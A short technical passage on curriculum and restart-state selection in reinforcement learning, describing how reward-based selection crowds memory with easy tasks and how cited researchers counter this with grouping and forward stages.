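Selecting states by reward can also narrow practice to easy tasks. If tasks differ in difficulty and the trainer keeps the highest-scoring episodes, easy tasks soon fill the memory, because every restart from one tends to produce another high score and add more states from the same task. Tavakoli and colleagues prevent this by grouping restarted episodes under the full attempt they came from and limiting the size of each group.

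States along a reference solution cover a narrow range, however carefully the trainer chooses among them. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the reverse stage narrowed the agent to few routes for this reason. A forward stage like theirs is the remedy, but they acknowledge that it can stall if its sampled prefixes don't reach the states the agent could learn from. For a fault at step 41, a trainer may therefore need to keep some late restarts running alongside the forward stage.
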